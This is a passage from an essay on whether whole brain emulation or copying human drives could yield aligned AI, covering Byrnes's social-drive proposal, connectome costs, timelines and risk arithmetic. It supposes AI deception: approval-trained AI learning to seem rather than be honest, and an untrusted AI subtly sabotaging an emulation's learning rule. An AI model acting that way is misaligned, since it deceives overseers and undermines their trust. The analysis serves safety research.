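Engineers could rule out model B by recording what Ruth does when she believes nobody will find out. But other models would remain, including one that is honest only about sums below a billion dollars, which is more than Ruth ever handled. If a situation has ten features that can each be present or absent, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations. Records of 200 of them leave 824 open, and 2⁸²⁴ different rules fit everything Ruth did. Nearly all of these rules are absurd, and a sensible learning method would never settle on them. Model B is worrying because it is simple and quite plausible.

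Training might even favour something like model B. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, says he thinks an AI that learns from people's approval would find it easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest. People react straight away to how honest the AI seems, so it gets constant practice at predicting that, whereas a lie that nobody notices produces no reaction to learn from.

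An accurate emulation of Ruth would contain whatever made her refuse, so it would not have to choose between the two rules. If that was a fear of inspectors, the emulation would sign the last statement, as Ruth would have. But copying the mechanism removes the risk that engineers will reproduce her record with motives that were not hers. That risk returns wherever they use machine learning to fill gaps in the scan.

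### Training on brain recordings

Recordings of Ruth's brain might help tell the two models apart. If she thinks of inspectors each time she refuses to sign, her brain activity should differ from that of someone who thinks only about whether the accounts are true. A model that had to predict her brain activity as well as her decisions would have fewer ways to match her decisions while getting her reasons wrong.

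*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reviews two proposals of this kind. The first, an embodied digital twin, is a model trained on recordings of brain activity and behaviour to predict what a brain and body will do next from what they have just done. Its makers then give it a simulated body in a virtual world. The second proposal is to train an existing AI system further on brain data, so that it represents the world more as people do. This is meant to help it learn from fewer examples and cope better with unfamiliar situations.

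Researchers have had some success with perception and language. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a model on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching videos. The model could also predict how the neurons would respond to quite different images, such as patterns of moving dots. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2025), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, trained speech models on brain scans of people listening to stories, which made the models better at tasks that depend on meaning. The mouse result is encouraging because a copy of a mechanism should make correct predictions outside its training data, as this model did. But predicting how a mouse's neurons respond to dots is very different from capturing an auditor's reasons for telling the truth.

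This method copies only values that leave a trace in the recordings, which probably excludes a lot. The scanners used on healthy people measure blood flow, and each point in the image averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Ruth's concern for pensioners and her fear of disgrace might look much the same at that scale. Electrodes give finer detail but reach only a small part of the brain. Ruth would also have to face real temptations while being recorded, which is hard to arrange in a scanner.

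Mineault and colleagues explain the risk of copying only part of a person using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for studying the brain: the problem it is solving, the procedure it uses to solve it, and how its cells carry out that procedure. Whole brain emulation copies the cells, which reproduces the other two levels as well, but it is slow and expensive. Models trained on recordings mostly aim to capture the procedure, and would need far less computing power to run. But nobody can say in advance which properties of the brain matter for safety, so a team that ignores the cells may leave out something crucial. Mineault and colleagues therefore recommend working at all three levels.

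### Copying the drives behind values

Engineers could instead copy what gives rise to values in people generally. In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2017), Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay trace human values to emotions that people share with other mammals. They draw on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who stimulated deep regions of animals' brains and identified seven emotional systems, including care, play, fear and rage. In their account, human values developed from these systems, human intelligence and thousands of years of culture. An AI with similar systems might care for the young and enjoy company, but it would also have rage, which would be undesirable. It would have to learn a great deal about human life before it knew that falsifying accounts is wrong.

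Byrnes has worked out a more detailed version for humans. He expects someone will eventually discover how the human cortex learns, or reinvent something like it, and build an AI that learns the same way. Such an AI would need a reward function, a piece of code that scores what happens, and it would come to want whatever scores well. People have innate drives that do the same job, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. He wants to find out which drives make people kind and write similar ones into the AI. In the conclusion to his *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he says neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how brains learn from rewards but almost none on which things the brain treats as rewarding.

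Byrnes thinks most human goodness comes from two drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes people feel good when a friend is happy and bad when a friend suffers. "Approval Reward" makes them feel good when someone they like or admire thinks well of them, and over time it gives them pride in being a certain kind of person. Each drive has an unpleasant counterpart that applies to enemies. One makes people enjoy an enemy's suffering, and the other makes them want to pick fights. Byrnes would leave both counterparts out of an AI.

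Neither sympathy nor the desire for approval would be safe alone. An extremely powerful AI with only sympathy might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin, because that would make them feel wonderful. The desire for approval counteracts this, since people who take pride in respecting others don't force happiness on them. But an AI that only wanted approval could get it by brainwashing people into adoring it. Byrnes hopes some balance between the two would work, but says he doesn't know what it is.

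He also has to make sure that the AI sympathises with the right things. People usually sympathise with their families and never with bacteria, but they differ about flies. Many can also learn to stop caring about a group of humans. An AI might treat humans as we treat bacteria, or care so much about teddy bears that it neglected people.

Honesty is the value that interests Byrnes most. He describes two ways to become a proud wine connoisseur. One person admires people who love wine and wants their admiration. Another simply loves wine, comes to admire others who share the taste, and then takes pride in being like them. An AI that acquired honesty in the first way would probably learn only to seem honest to the people it admired, so Byrnes prefers the second. He would give the AI an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding things, and hope that these grew into pride in telling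 the truth. He believes his own scruples about honesty developed this way.

His account of those scruples also shows how hard it is to tell model A from model B, even in oneself. When he is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. This is alarming in a template for AI, because a superintelligence could find lies that nobody would ever discover. But he notices that he worries about getting caught even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, and that he happily annoys people by disagreeing with them in public when he is sure he is right. He concludes that he mostly cares about being honest, and that getting caught is just how he pictures failure. He may be correct, but introspection is weak evidence. He also thinks an AI with great power would keep this kind of honesty only if its makers set that honesty up in the right way.

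The programme is still at an early stage. In his December 2025 annual review, *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes listed the theoretical groundwork he had laid and admitted that he did not yet know what an AI with human-like social instincts would do. He most feared that these instincts make people behave well only while they live at human speed, among other humans, with nobody too powerful. In his 2026 notes, he proposes an AI that loves finding out the truth, tells people even when they don't want to hear it, and leaves the decisions to them. He expects this plan to fail, though he thinks the others he has considered are worse. Nobody can test it properly yet, because the kind of AI it is meant for does not exist.

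Even if the plan worked, the AI would not have any particular person's values. Ruth's honesty came from her drives and from fifty years of experience with parents, friends and false invoices. Mineault and colleagues point out that identical twins can lead very different lives. An AI with Ruth's drives but a different upbringing would be at best like her twin, so we could infer little about its character from the evidence of Ruth's. Someone who wants only broadly human values, as Chalmers does, might accept this.

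Eth mentions a way to use a particular person's drives without copying any part of the person. Engineers would connect an AI to that person's brain. The person would supply the motivation and the AI would do most of the thinking, much as the brain's emotional centres motivate the rest of it. The connection would be very hard to build, and the AI would constantly have to wait for a slow human. Eth suggests that both problems would be easier with an emulated person, who could think faster and whose brain would already be software, but the project would then have to build the whole emulation first.

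### Choosing which traits to keep

The strongest reason to copy only part of a person is that people have serious faults. Mineault and colleagues doubt that humans are safe, because people wage war, favour their own families and groups, and are easy to manipulate. A faithful copy of a brain would reproduce these faults along with the brain's strengths, and copying an exemplary person such as Gandhi would raise difficult questions about identity and values. Mineault and colleagues instead propose selective copying, in which researchers identify the features of the brain that make people safe and reproduce only those. Their examples are reliable perception, the capacity to cooperate, and theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and want.

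Copying only part of a person has advantages over emulating the whole person. If researchers understood the features they copied, they could check whether the copy had them, which they could not do with a brain they had reproduced without understanding it. They could also leave out spite and the wish to dominate, which even the best source person may have to some degree.

But a team that copies selectively has to decide which traits are good, and its choices will reflect its own opinions. This brings back much of the problem of specifying values. Byrnes, for example, is inclined to make his AI care about people and not about animals, reasoning that animals would then be treated well to the extent that people want it. Many people would strongly disagree, and the treatment of billions of pigs and chickens could depend on what engineers had trained software to recognise as a face.

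One reply is that choosing traits is easier than defining them. The programmer who wanted to maximise happiness had to define it in terms of arithmetic and computer memory. A team that copies the circuits for sympathy only has to identify them, without knowing how they work. The choices are also fewer and cruder, and most people would agree to leave out the enjoyment of suffering. I think this is a good reply as far as the list of traits goes.

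The team cannot learn from it how the chosen traits will behave together. Theory of mind helps a nurse comfort a patient and a con artist find a victim, so it makes an AI safer only if the AI also has the right motives. A trait that looks bad alone may also support a good one. Ruth's stubbornness maddens her husband, but it may be what lets her refuse a powerful client to his face. If engineers removed it, they might get an auditor who knows the accounts are false and feels sorry for the pensioners, but signs anyway.

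Copying only some of a person's traits also gives up the best evidence emulation offers about how the copy will behave, which is the person's past behavior. People have watched Ruth for thirty years and know roughly how someone with her combination of traits, faults included, behaves. Nobody has met Ruth without her stubbornness, or a mind with human sympathy and no human spite. Such a mind might be better than any person, but its makers would have to test it to establish this, as they would with any other new kind of AI.

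## Whether emulation could come first, and what trying for it would do

Eth and Salamon both wanted emulations to arrive before other kinds of advanced AI, so that emulated people could help make that AI safe. The plan fails if companies build the AI first. As of late 2026, the companies are far ahead, and some people who worry about AI safety think trying to overtake them would make things worse.

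### Worms, flies and mice

For nearly forty years, neuroscientists have had the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, but they still cannot emulate the worm. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the most advanced simulation of a whole animal in 2026 is BAAIWorm, which reproduces the worm's basic movements. BAAIWorm's synapse strengths never change, so it cannot learn, and it doesn't copy any particular worm.

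Researchers have got further with the fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. Mapping its wiring took five years. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a model that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built from this map in 2024. They sent simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread. The neurons fired much as they do in real flies, and the model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming. But the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere, and the model could not fly, court or learn.

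Nobody has mapped all the connections in a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. Existing computer models of the mouse brain cover parts of it, such as a column of 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with as many neurons as a human brain, but simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours on 14,000 graphics processors. They had to guess the wiring, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the connections of a real one.

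The failure with the worm comes from a lack of data rather than computing power, since a chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet captured every signal from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about half the neurons of a worm that is held still, and less than a third if it can crawl, because software can't follow its bending body. In mice, microscopes can record a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would take 17.2 trillion measurements a second, 860,000 times as many.

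Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of single cells to cover only a small part of large brains for the foreseeable future, so they want to use small animals to learn how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure. This requires both recordings and maps of the same animals' brains, and such data are exceptionally rare.

### What a human connectome would cost

Mineault and colleagues put the cost of a human connectome at $20 trillion to $59 trillion by electron microscopy, and possibly under $1 billion with newer optical methods. Most of the difference probably comes from labour. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that paying people to correct the traced neurons would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger. Multiplying the totals by 2,400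 gives

2,400 × $7.2 billion ≈ $17 trillion and 2,400 × $21.3 billion ≈ $51 trillion

which is close to the range for electron microscopy.

Several inventions have since cut the cost. Expansion microscopy soaks the tissue in a gel that swells to about twenty times its original size, so synapses become visible under ordinary light microscopes. Protein "barcodes" light up each neuron in its own colour, which makes it easier to follow from one slice to the next. Software from Google now does much of the correcting. Schons thinks these advances could produce a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million.

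At that price per cubic millimetre, a human brain would still cost $240 billion, so a figure under $1 billion depends on a further large improvement. Djbinder's estimate is nearly as optimistic, at about $4 billion if engineers can combine the best method of preparing tissue with much faster microscopes. Those microscopes exist, but their resolution is not yet high enough. Scanning one brain in a year would take about 16,000 of them and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers to process 1.2 million blocks of tissue.

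The finished map would show which neurons connect, but that would not be enough to run them. Expansion microscopy can supply some of the molecular detail that electron microscopes miss. It uses antibodies to mark four to six kinds of molecule at a time, and perhaps 20 over repeated rounds. Schons warns that modellers might need hundreds. If they discovered this after scanning Ruth, they could not collect the missing data, because the scan would have destroyed her brain.

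They would also need the rules by which her neurons change as she learns. The most direct approach is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and take them apart at set times to see what has changed. Djbinder estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be needed. But the rules may be similar enough across people that most of this work would only have to be done once.

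### Which is likely to arrive first

Schons, who helped write the State of Brain Emulation Report, expects the first human emulation by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He assumes that someone will first emulate a brain of under a million neurons, and then a mouse brain in the 2030s. He adds that the human emulation could easily take another 20 to 50 years. He doesn't expect AI to shorten the schedule by much, because the work depends on chemistry and on laboratory skills that take years to learn. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

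Djbinder suspects that even this forecast describes a generic brain that cannot learn. That may be unfair, since Schons says any viable emulation must include changes in wiring. But a generic brain would be useless to a project that chose Ruth for her honesty, and copying a particular person faithfully would presumably take longer.

It would take an extraordinary slowdown in AI or an extraordinary breakthrough in neuroscience for emulation to come before AGI. As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. Djbinder expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. In 2023, an engineer who had worked on the fly connectome at Princeton was already "pretty firmly of the belief" that AGI would come well before emulation.

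At a workshop on speeding up emulation for safety, the Foresight Institute (2023) listed conditions under which the strategy could work. AGI must not be very close, a concerted effort must be able to make emulation arrive much sooner, and the effort must not create serious new risks. The first condition now looks doubtful. The second may hold, because the field is so small that AI-scale funding could change its prospects, but new laboratories take years to build and staff. A project four years ahead of its rivals in emulation, as in Salamon's example, could still be twenty years behind the AI companies.

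80,000 Hours points out that this slow progress should give society some warning and time to prepare, because researchers will very likely emulate a roundworm before a person. The warning may be short, though, because some obstacles are peculiar to small animals. A crawling worm is harder to record than a mouse with a microscope fixed to its head, so worm emulation could arrive late and mouse emulation soon afterwards.

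### A halt to AI development

Emulation could still come first if governments stopped the development of more advanced AI for long enough. If Schons is right about the late 2040s, the halt would have to last more than twenty years. Suppose that it has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. The probability that it survives for twenty years is then

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

and at 10% a year it is only about 12%.

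The halt would have to cover brain-like AI as well as language models, and it would become harder to enforce as neuroscience advanced. Every discovery about how people learn would bring emulation closer, but it might also help someone build a forbidden AI more cheaply.

A much shorter halt might be enough if it began after AI had become good at research. Djbinder considers this the most favourable case for emulation, and assumes that AI could then help people build one in about a year. The memo also asks how much it would help to spend money on emulation now. If the halt has a chance *h* of collapsing each month and the work takes *T* months, then finishing Δ months sooner matters only if the halt collapses during those Δ months. The probability of this is roughly

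*h*Δ*e*^(−*hT*)

This probability is greatest when *h* = 1/*T*, where it equals Δ/(*eT*), because a very stable halt leaves plenty of time even without the time saved, and a very unstable one ends too soon with or without it. Djbinder guesses that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months, so with *T* = 12 months the probability is at most 0.3 / (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%.

The 0.3 months is the weakest number here because it depends on the assumption that advanced AI would quickly redo most of what neuroscientists had achieved by then. A full set of working microscopes or a well-tested mouse emulation might save more time. But djbinder also gives only a 1% chance that emulations are useful and governments both agree to a halt, and better microscopes would not change that chance.

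### Emulations built by AI

Another possibility, which Salamon raised in 2011, is that people might use a limited AGI, only partly under their control, to build emulations that could then help with more sophisticated AGI. Emulation would then have to come before only the most dangerous kind of advanced AI.

Even a superintelligent AI would have to wait for cells to grow and chemicals to soak into tissue. Djbinder divides the work into stages that mostly have to follow one another:

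| Stage | Time needed | Why AI can't do it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the rules that neurons follow | 3–12 months | Each batch of neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 months | Each failed attempt costs weeks or months |
| Scanning a person | 2–4 months | Preparing the tissue takes several weeks, however many microscopes there are |

These stages add up to between 7 and 20 months. A three-month human scan would need about 64,000 microscopes. Testing could take longer than the table suggests, because nobody can learn in four months whether a copy's values stay the same for a year.

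People would also be using an AI they did not fully trust to build a mind they meant to trust completely. The AI could deliberately get the copy's learning rule slightly wrong to make the copy easy to influence, and the copy might still seem exactly like Ruth for months. Human engineers could check the AI's microscopes and much of its chemistry, but the subtle faults that matter most for values are the hardest to find. If people could trust the AI with this work, they might also be able to trust it with alignment research, and would then have less need to emulate Ruth. The plan makes most sense for an AI that is reliable on technical tasks that people can check, but that nobody wants to leave in charge.

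There would also be few emulations. Djbinder estimates that each would need about 20,000 standard early-2020s AI chips, so 1% of the world's AI computing power in 2027 could run about 50. That is enough for a research group or a council of advisers, but AI systems would be doing the same kinds of work at a tiny fraction of the cost, so emulations would be worth having only for jobs that needed a particular person's judgement.

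An emulation might also be useful to study. A commenter on a post by Byrnes suggests that an aligned AI could examine one to learn what people value, even if the emulation ran too slowly to do any work. Djbinder replies that language models have already learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and that researchers can interview living people without cutting up their brains. The reply seems right about ordinary values. An emulation could still show what a person would conclude after decades of thought, but only if it stayed accurate for that long, which is the hardest thing to achieve.

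### How the research could make AI more dangerous

An attempt at emulation might fail and still help someone else build a dangerous AI. Salamon said that emulation needs hardware, brain imaging, and the neuroscience to interpret the images. She thought all three would also speed up brain-like AI, though she was less certain of this than of any other part of her case. Bostrom expected the work to contribute to neuromorphic AI before it produced a good emulation, and he considered neuromorphic AI the most dangerous kind.

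Participants in a small workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit estimated an 85% chance that neuromorphic AI would precede emulation. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a LessWrong discussion of the workshop's report, quotes its conclusion that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology. The participants reached this conclusion because they thought a push for emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. They also thought the alternative was dangerous, giving humanity roughly a 14% chance of a good outcome if AI designed from scratch came first. The report acknowledged many shortcomings in its method of gathering these opinions.

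One commenter in the discussion couldn't see why neuromorphic AI should come first, arguing that a model of a neuron is as far from a mind as a transistor is from an AI program. Another replied that evolution already shaped neurons to produce intelligence, and that engineers could copy how they are arranged in the brain, starting with its simpler parts. This is reasonable, though engineers can copy only the arrangements they have worked out.

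The essay that objected to filling gaps in an emulation by machine learning has since argued against the research in more detail. It accepts that a true emulation of a person would be very useful, but objects to partial emulations, which are working models of some parts or functions of a brain. Some things about the brain are much easier to copy than others, so for years researchers will have useful pieces but no emulation of a whole person. An accurate model of how one neuron changes over a week might be enough to suggest a better way of training AI. The essay suggests that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems in emulation would do harm.

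AI companies would be better placed than neuroscientists to exploit these pieces, because their business is finding uses for new methods. The essay mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where a neuroscientist hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm". Secrecy would not solve the problem for long, because people change jobs and just knowing that something is possible encourages others to try it. Even a project that tried to copy a brain without understanding it would in practice need to build and test small models along the way.

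*Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) reports another worry, from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk. An emulation might gain an advantage by giving up part of its humanity, so an emulation project could itself produce a dangerous emulation that is capable but not quite human. This is the dip in Eth's J-curve, and the project could end up there without anyone stealing its ideas.

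### Replies to the objection

At the same 2019 workshop, Sandberg and Randal Koene, who founded the emulation charity Carboncopies, concluded that emulation might not help AI research much. Emulators need to know what each neuron does at a low level, whereas AI developers want to know the general principles by which the brain learns. Eth draws a similar distinction. Scanning brains may therefore help emulation more than it helps AI. For example, Ruth's emulators would need a stored map of her brain, but the map would be of little use to a company that wanted a faster learning algorithm.

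Byrnes doubts that anyone could emulate a brain without understanding it. Nobody can measure and simulate every molecule, so somebody has to decide which details can be left out, which requires knowing what the brain's parts are for. By then they would know enough to build a brain-like AI. This is a serious problem for Sandberg and Koene's view, because the most plausible ways of making emulation practical all involve leaving details out.

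Yet Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, wants to speed up brain mapping. A map of an adult's cortex mostly records what that person has learned, so it reveals little about how the cortex learns. A wiring diagram would help much more in understanding the small circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that supply innate drives, including the social drives he hopes to copy into AI. Researchers now focus on the cortex, and he fears they will learn to build brain-like AI before they know how to make it kind.

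*Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, by Marblestone and Payne, makes much the same case. It points out that existing maps of cubic millimetres of cortex leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociability. Mapping those structures might help researchers design better reward functions for AI than those based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that companies collect from people.

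Byrnes adds that a stored human connectome would give emulation a chance. As soon as neuroscientists understood the brain well enough to build a brain-like AI, they could start building an emulation from the stored connectome. The two would then arrive at about the same time, and with very good secrecy and some luck, the emulation's makers might have a few years before anyone else built a brain-like AI. Among several possible obstacles, he notes that AI developers could replace any part of the brain they didn't understand with an artificial one, while emulators would have to wait until they understood it. Emulators might also need data the connectome did not contain.

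His timeline has held up less well than his reasoning. In 2023 he wrote that it was not crazy to hope for the connectome of a whole primate brain in the 2020s and a human one in the 2030s. The Princeton engineer replied that even a whole mouse brain within about ten years was somewhat optimistic, and as of 2026 nobody has completed one.

Eth recommends a different technology, nanoscale neural probes, which would be small enough to record activity inside the cells of a living brain. He thinks emulation is unlikely without them, because researchers can't learn what a synapse does from dead tissue. Probes should help emulation more than they help neuromorphic AI, whose designers can invent a substitute for anything they don't understand.

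Eth admits that the probes would also help neuromorphic AI to overtake AI designed from scratch, but he expects this to matter less. Suppose that without the probes, neuromorphic AI would arrive in 2050, emulation in 2053 and AI designed from scratch in 2070. If the probes bring neuromorphic AI forward by five years and emulation by ten, emulation arrives in 2043 and neuromorphic AI in 2045. Emulation now comes first, and AI designed from scratch still comes last. But if AI designed from scratch arrives in 2032, which now seems much more likely than 2070, it comes first with or without the probes.

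Rapid progress in AI weakens the objection to emulation research in the same way. Language models have become highly capable with little help from brain research, and the essay that opposes emulation accepts that AI has so far taken few ideas from neuroscience. Djbinder estimates that $100 million spent on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. If language models continue to improve, the research will probably neither save the world nor do it much harm. Byrnes expects them to stop improving before they transform the world. If he is right, there is more time for emulation, but partial emulations might give AI developers what they are missing.

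### One dangerous step or two

Bostrom argues that if emulation came first, people would still face the arrival of a more powerful kind of AI, because a designed AI does not have to work like a human brain, as an emulation does. He calls this the second transition. Humanity would have to survive the arrival of fast, copyable people and then of superintelligent AI. If superintelligent AI came first and went well, it could handle any later emulations, so there would be only one dangerous step.

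Eth replies that the second step would be less dangerous if fast, carefully chosen emulations were in charge of it. They would lose little by waiting, so if neuromorphic AI were easier to build but less safe, they could spend the extra years working towards a safer design. But Eth also notes that an economy full of emulations might be much more competitive than ours, and that firms might drop safeguards they felt they could not afford.

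Salamon thinks emulations might also be more cautious than we are. They would have more to lose because they could live indefinitely, and they would already have seen one radical technology change the world. She cites Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. That minimum would stop falling for emulations that sped up along with their computers.

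A commenter on the workshop report objects that emulation would speed up everybody. Careless AI developers would gain as many extra years of thought as careful ones, so the careful ones would still have to win a race. Another commenter replies that the race would be fairer. Safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI, so at present safety researchers would need a huge advantage to finish first. With emulation, they would only need to develop the emulations slightly before the others, and could then take their time building safe AI. That small lead would be enough only if it gave them control of most of the emulations or if the emulations ran very fast, and djbinder's estimate of five times human speed makes the second condition doubtful.

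Some simple arithmetic shows when two steps are better than one. Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if people face advanced AI without emulations, *e* the risk from the arrival of emulations, and *b* the risk from advanced AI if emulations are there to help. Emulation first is safer when

(1 − *e*)(1 − *b*) > 1 − *a*

If *a* is 30% and *e* is 10%, then *b* must be below 22%. The emulations would have to remove about a quarter of the original risk just to offset the risk they introduced. The table gives the highest acceptable value of *b* in other cases.

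| Risk without emulations (*a*) | Emulations bring a 5% risk | Emulations bring a 10% risk | Emulations bring a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0% | Never worth it |
| 30% | 26% | 22% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 58% | 56% | 50% |

Optimists about AI should therefore agree with Bostrom, and pessimists with Eth. At *a* = 60%, even a quite dangerous first step is worthwhile if emulations reduce the second risk by a sixth. But the two risks are probably connected. If the people who control the first emulations choose them badly, those emulations will also manage the second step, and *b* could exceed *a*.

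The table also assumes that a project aiming at emulation gets emulation. Suppose, as the 2011 workshop's figure suggests, that it does so only 15% of the time and otherwise ends up with neuromorphic AI. Take the workshop's 14% chance of a good outcome from AI designed from scratch, and suppose that emulation first would raise this to 45%. If *n* is the chance of a good outcome from neuromorphic AI, the attempt is worth making when

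0.15 × 0.45 + 0.85*n* > 0.14

which requires *n* to be above about 8.5%. Someone who thinks neuromorphic AI is only slightly more dangerous than AI designed from scratch should then favour the attempt, but someone who thinks it has half the chance of going well should oppose it.
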